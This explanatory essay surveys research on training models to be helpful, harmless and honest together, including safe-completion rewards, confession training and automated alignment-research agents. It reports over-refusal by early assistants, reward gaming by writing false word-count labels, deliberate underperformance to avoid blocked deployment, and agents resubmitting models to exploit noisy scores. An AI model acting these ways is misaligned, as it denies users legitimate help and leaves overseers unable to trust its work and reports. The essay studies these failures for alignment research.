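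The headline improvements are all measured against H³Fusion. On LLaMA-2-7B, TrinityX, an earlier method from the same researchers, had a higher win rate (96.8%) and honesty score (98.7%) than the combined AlignX model, and a nearly identical share of unsafe answers (30.0%). The AlignX paper's text and tables also differ in places. For example, the paper reports the same honesty score as both 69.4% and 79.4%.

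These numbers don't show how often a single answer is helpful, safe and honest, because each quality has its own test questions. Even the honesty score is the product of two separate averages, the share of truthful answers and the share of informative ones, so it doesn't show how many answers were both truthful and informative.

### Harmlessness data with no good refusals

Anthropic's first assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this to training too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model could score very well on harmlessness by replying "I can't answer that", and learning when to give that reply was easier than learning to be useful.

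The data made this worse. To explore how the models could fail, Anthropic had asked raters to choose the *more* harmful response at each turn of an adversarial conversation. The conversations therefore became steadily more harmful, and the later turns contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Models could learn from this data what to avoid, but almost nothing about which refusals were best.

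A bare refusal already scored about as high on harmlessness as the data allowed, so there was little gradient towards a better one. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the exaggerated responses. The researchers planned to fix the rest by asking raters to choose the best response instead of the worst.

### Paying for safe partial help

OpenAI later rewarded models directly for better refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts from a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, gave exact electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same information in different words. Training had focused on how the question was worded,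 even though the danger lay in the answer.

Their replacement, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model reads the written safety policy for a category of request and produces examples of reasoning and answers, and a judge model removes the unsafe ones. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the new model three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

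r = h × s

for each response. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that complies fully with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, can be high for either of two reasons. Direct help does what the user asked. Indirect help serves the user's wider goals and well-being, through relevant alternatives or a clear explanation of why the model is refusing.

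Here are some invented scores for a request where full instructions would be dangerous. The last column is a simple reward for refusing:

| Response | h | s | h × s | Refusal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with some restricted detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
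| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The refusal reward scores the harmless overview as low as the full instructions and doesn't reward improving on a flat refusal. The product rises in small steps from both ends of the table towards the overview, so a model that complies too readily can improve by leaving out details, and one that refuses too readily can improve by adding alternatives.

Indirect help also makes the product less likely to reward risky attempts, because a refusal that offers such help can score above zero. In this example, the overview always scores 0.6. A full answer scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is a severe violation, so it scores higher than the overview on average only if it is safe more than 60% of the time.

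That limit is still lenient for dangerous subjects. Even if the safe alternative scored 0.9, a full answer with a 5% chance of a severe violation would score higher, averaging 0.95. A scorer that rated indirect help too highly could cause the opposite error, rewarding the model for offering alternatives to someone whose harmless question deserved a plain answer.

### The comparison with refusal training

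To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, identical except for the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The test had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. Another model sorted the prompts by intent and graded each answer as safe or unsafe. It then rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the averages include only the safe answers:

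| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | similar | small gain | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | similar | gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The purpose of a dual-use request is unclear and could be legitimate or harmful. The controlled pair's difference in safety appeared on these requests, where judging intent works worst. The results were good except for a small loss of safety on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

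The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3. Replacing flat refusals with ones that include safety advice therefore adds a point almost by definition. That may well be an improvement, but it doesn't mean the model does more of what users asked. Leaving out unsafe answers can also distort the average, because a model that answers the hard prompts unsafely is rated only on the easier ones.

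People reached similar conclusions without seeing OpenAI's policy. Between three and five reviewers judged pairs of answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

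In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training. The share for GPT-5 Thinking was half that for o3. Reviewers again tended to favour the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm. This question comes closest to testing the joint requirement, because reviewers judge the same answer by both standards.

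The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the one given safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, a graded safety score rewards a model for making an unsafe answer less harmful.

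The controlled pair of models shows that much of the old trade-off between safety and helpfulness was avoidable on these prompts, since a model of the same design was more helpful than the refusal-trained one and, on average, at least as safe. The old reward had left out the responses between refusal and full compliance. It is less clear how much multiplying the scores contributed, because the new training also changed the fine-tuning examples, and no version used a sum or a gate for comparison.

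### Admissions that lose to confident errors

A better safety score doesn't solve the problem of honesty. In a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's best preference model chose the preferred answer 86% of the time, compared with the 75% that another group had reported for people. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes three cases in which the model was confidently wrong. In all three, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

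In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One reply admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a detailed explanation with subtle mistakes, and the preference model scored it much higher. The first reply has the same form as the combined answer in the library example, which raters valued most but which was difficult to reach through training. If the reward model scores a confident falsehood higher, training that finds the highest reward will find the wrong answer. Neither a better training path nor a larger network would correct this, because the fault is in the reward model. People wrote both replies, so they were unlike the model-written responses the preference model was trained on, which may explain why its scores were so wrong.

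OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes a way to reward honesty even when the score for the main answer is faulty. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a second output, called a confession, in which the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, reports whether it met each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

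*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to confess could work even with a judge that can be fooled. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns more reward on average. The model must then write a confession, and denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission is easy to write and check, because the model can point to the trick. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

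One experiment used a task that asked for alternating sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. During training, the main model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its true length, and the judge often accepted the label. The same judge scored the main model's confessions, yet these became more accurate over time. By the end of training, they reported nearly every failure.

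In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking failed to follow instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this is a share of all cases, the proportion of violations confessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. At a rate of 4.4%, a model that broke the rules in 10% of cases would have failed to confess nearly half of its violations, while one that broke them in 80% of cases would have confessed almost all of them. OpenAI says that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

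A later comparison of confessions before and after training supports the idea that training helps. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to give the misbehaviour as its reason for failing an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment and so had a motive to underperform. It often admitted to giving wrong answers without admitting why, though Barak and colleagues describe most of these confessions as borderline.

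### What confessions leave unchanged

A small independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B partly confirmed the results. A 4-billion-parameter model judged the main answers, and a word-counting program checked the confessions. This made the test of confessions easier than OpenAI's, which used a weak judge for the confessions too. The prompt also asked the model to write a word count after each sentence, so the model did not discover this trick during training. Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more honest, but the share of answers that met the word limits stayed between 3% and 10%.

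Further tests pressured the same model to look good. Its confessions stayed honest when the system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against a score. When the prompt told the model to claim full compliance even when this was false, only about 3% of confessions after a failure were honest. Making models count every word before confessing removed most of the mistaken claims, which suggests that the models had failed to check their work rather than lied about it.

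The main answer can remain as dishonest as before, because its reward is the same. In the library example, the model could keep guessing the year with full confidence and admit the guess only when asked to confess. If the developer then lowered the main reward whenever the model confessed, the model would gain from hiding its faults, and the method would no longer work.

Confessions therefore split the joint requirement across two outputs. This removes competition between the rewards, but both outputs still come from the same parameters, so their gradients may still conflict. The split is useful for monitoring. The judge does not need to know the right answer, so developers can train confessions alongside ordinary tasks of every kind. But a model may honestly answer every question in the form and leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor reading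 the model's written reasoning often did better than one reading its confessions, at least on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer.

### Automated searches for better training

By 2026 researchers had begun to let AI systems search for training methods that improve several measures at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, made-up claims and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

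closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a large gain on one benchmark couldn't make up for neglecting another. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have the same ordinary average as three shares of 0.4, but their geometric mean is 0 instead of 0.4.

A rule this strict would leave ordinary gradient-based training on a plateau whenever one share was stuck at zero. Unlike such training, the agents saw the result for each benchmark as well as the combined score, so they could tell what to fix even when a method's total was zero. They could also abandon a method and try a different one.

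Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The target models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise this way. A check on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions excluded a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score lay below the original score, so a small loss of capability could pass.

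The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores overstates how good a method is, and some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Of 1,601 methods, 39 were excluded for cheating, 26 of them for such resubmissions.

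Because repairing one failure can make another worse, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, produced a model that scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to draw out the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

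Training could therefore reduce some of these failures in the early version without increasing others. A small amount of training improved the combined score within the researchers' limits, which is also evidence against a high barrier around that starting point. However, the model had already received some alignment training, so the 2,400 examples do not account for the whole improvement. The agent also selected its methods using the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

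### Possible causes of a failed test

If a finished model completes its tasks but fails a test of whether it stays within the scope its developer authorised, training has not met the joint requirement. The test result alone does not show why.

Some tasks might be impossible to finish without exceeding the permitted scope, which would be a true conflict. A model that stops to ask permission might finish fewer tasks until it learns to continue properly after the reply, which would be a barrier. Violations might have been so rare in training that nearly every group of attempts got the same score for staying in scope, which would be a plateau. Or the scorer might have checked only whether the model finished the task, and so rewarded the violations. Demonstrations of asking permission would then do little lasting good, because later reinforcement learning would undo their effect.
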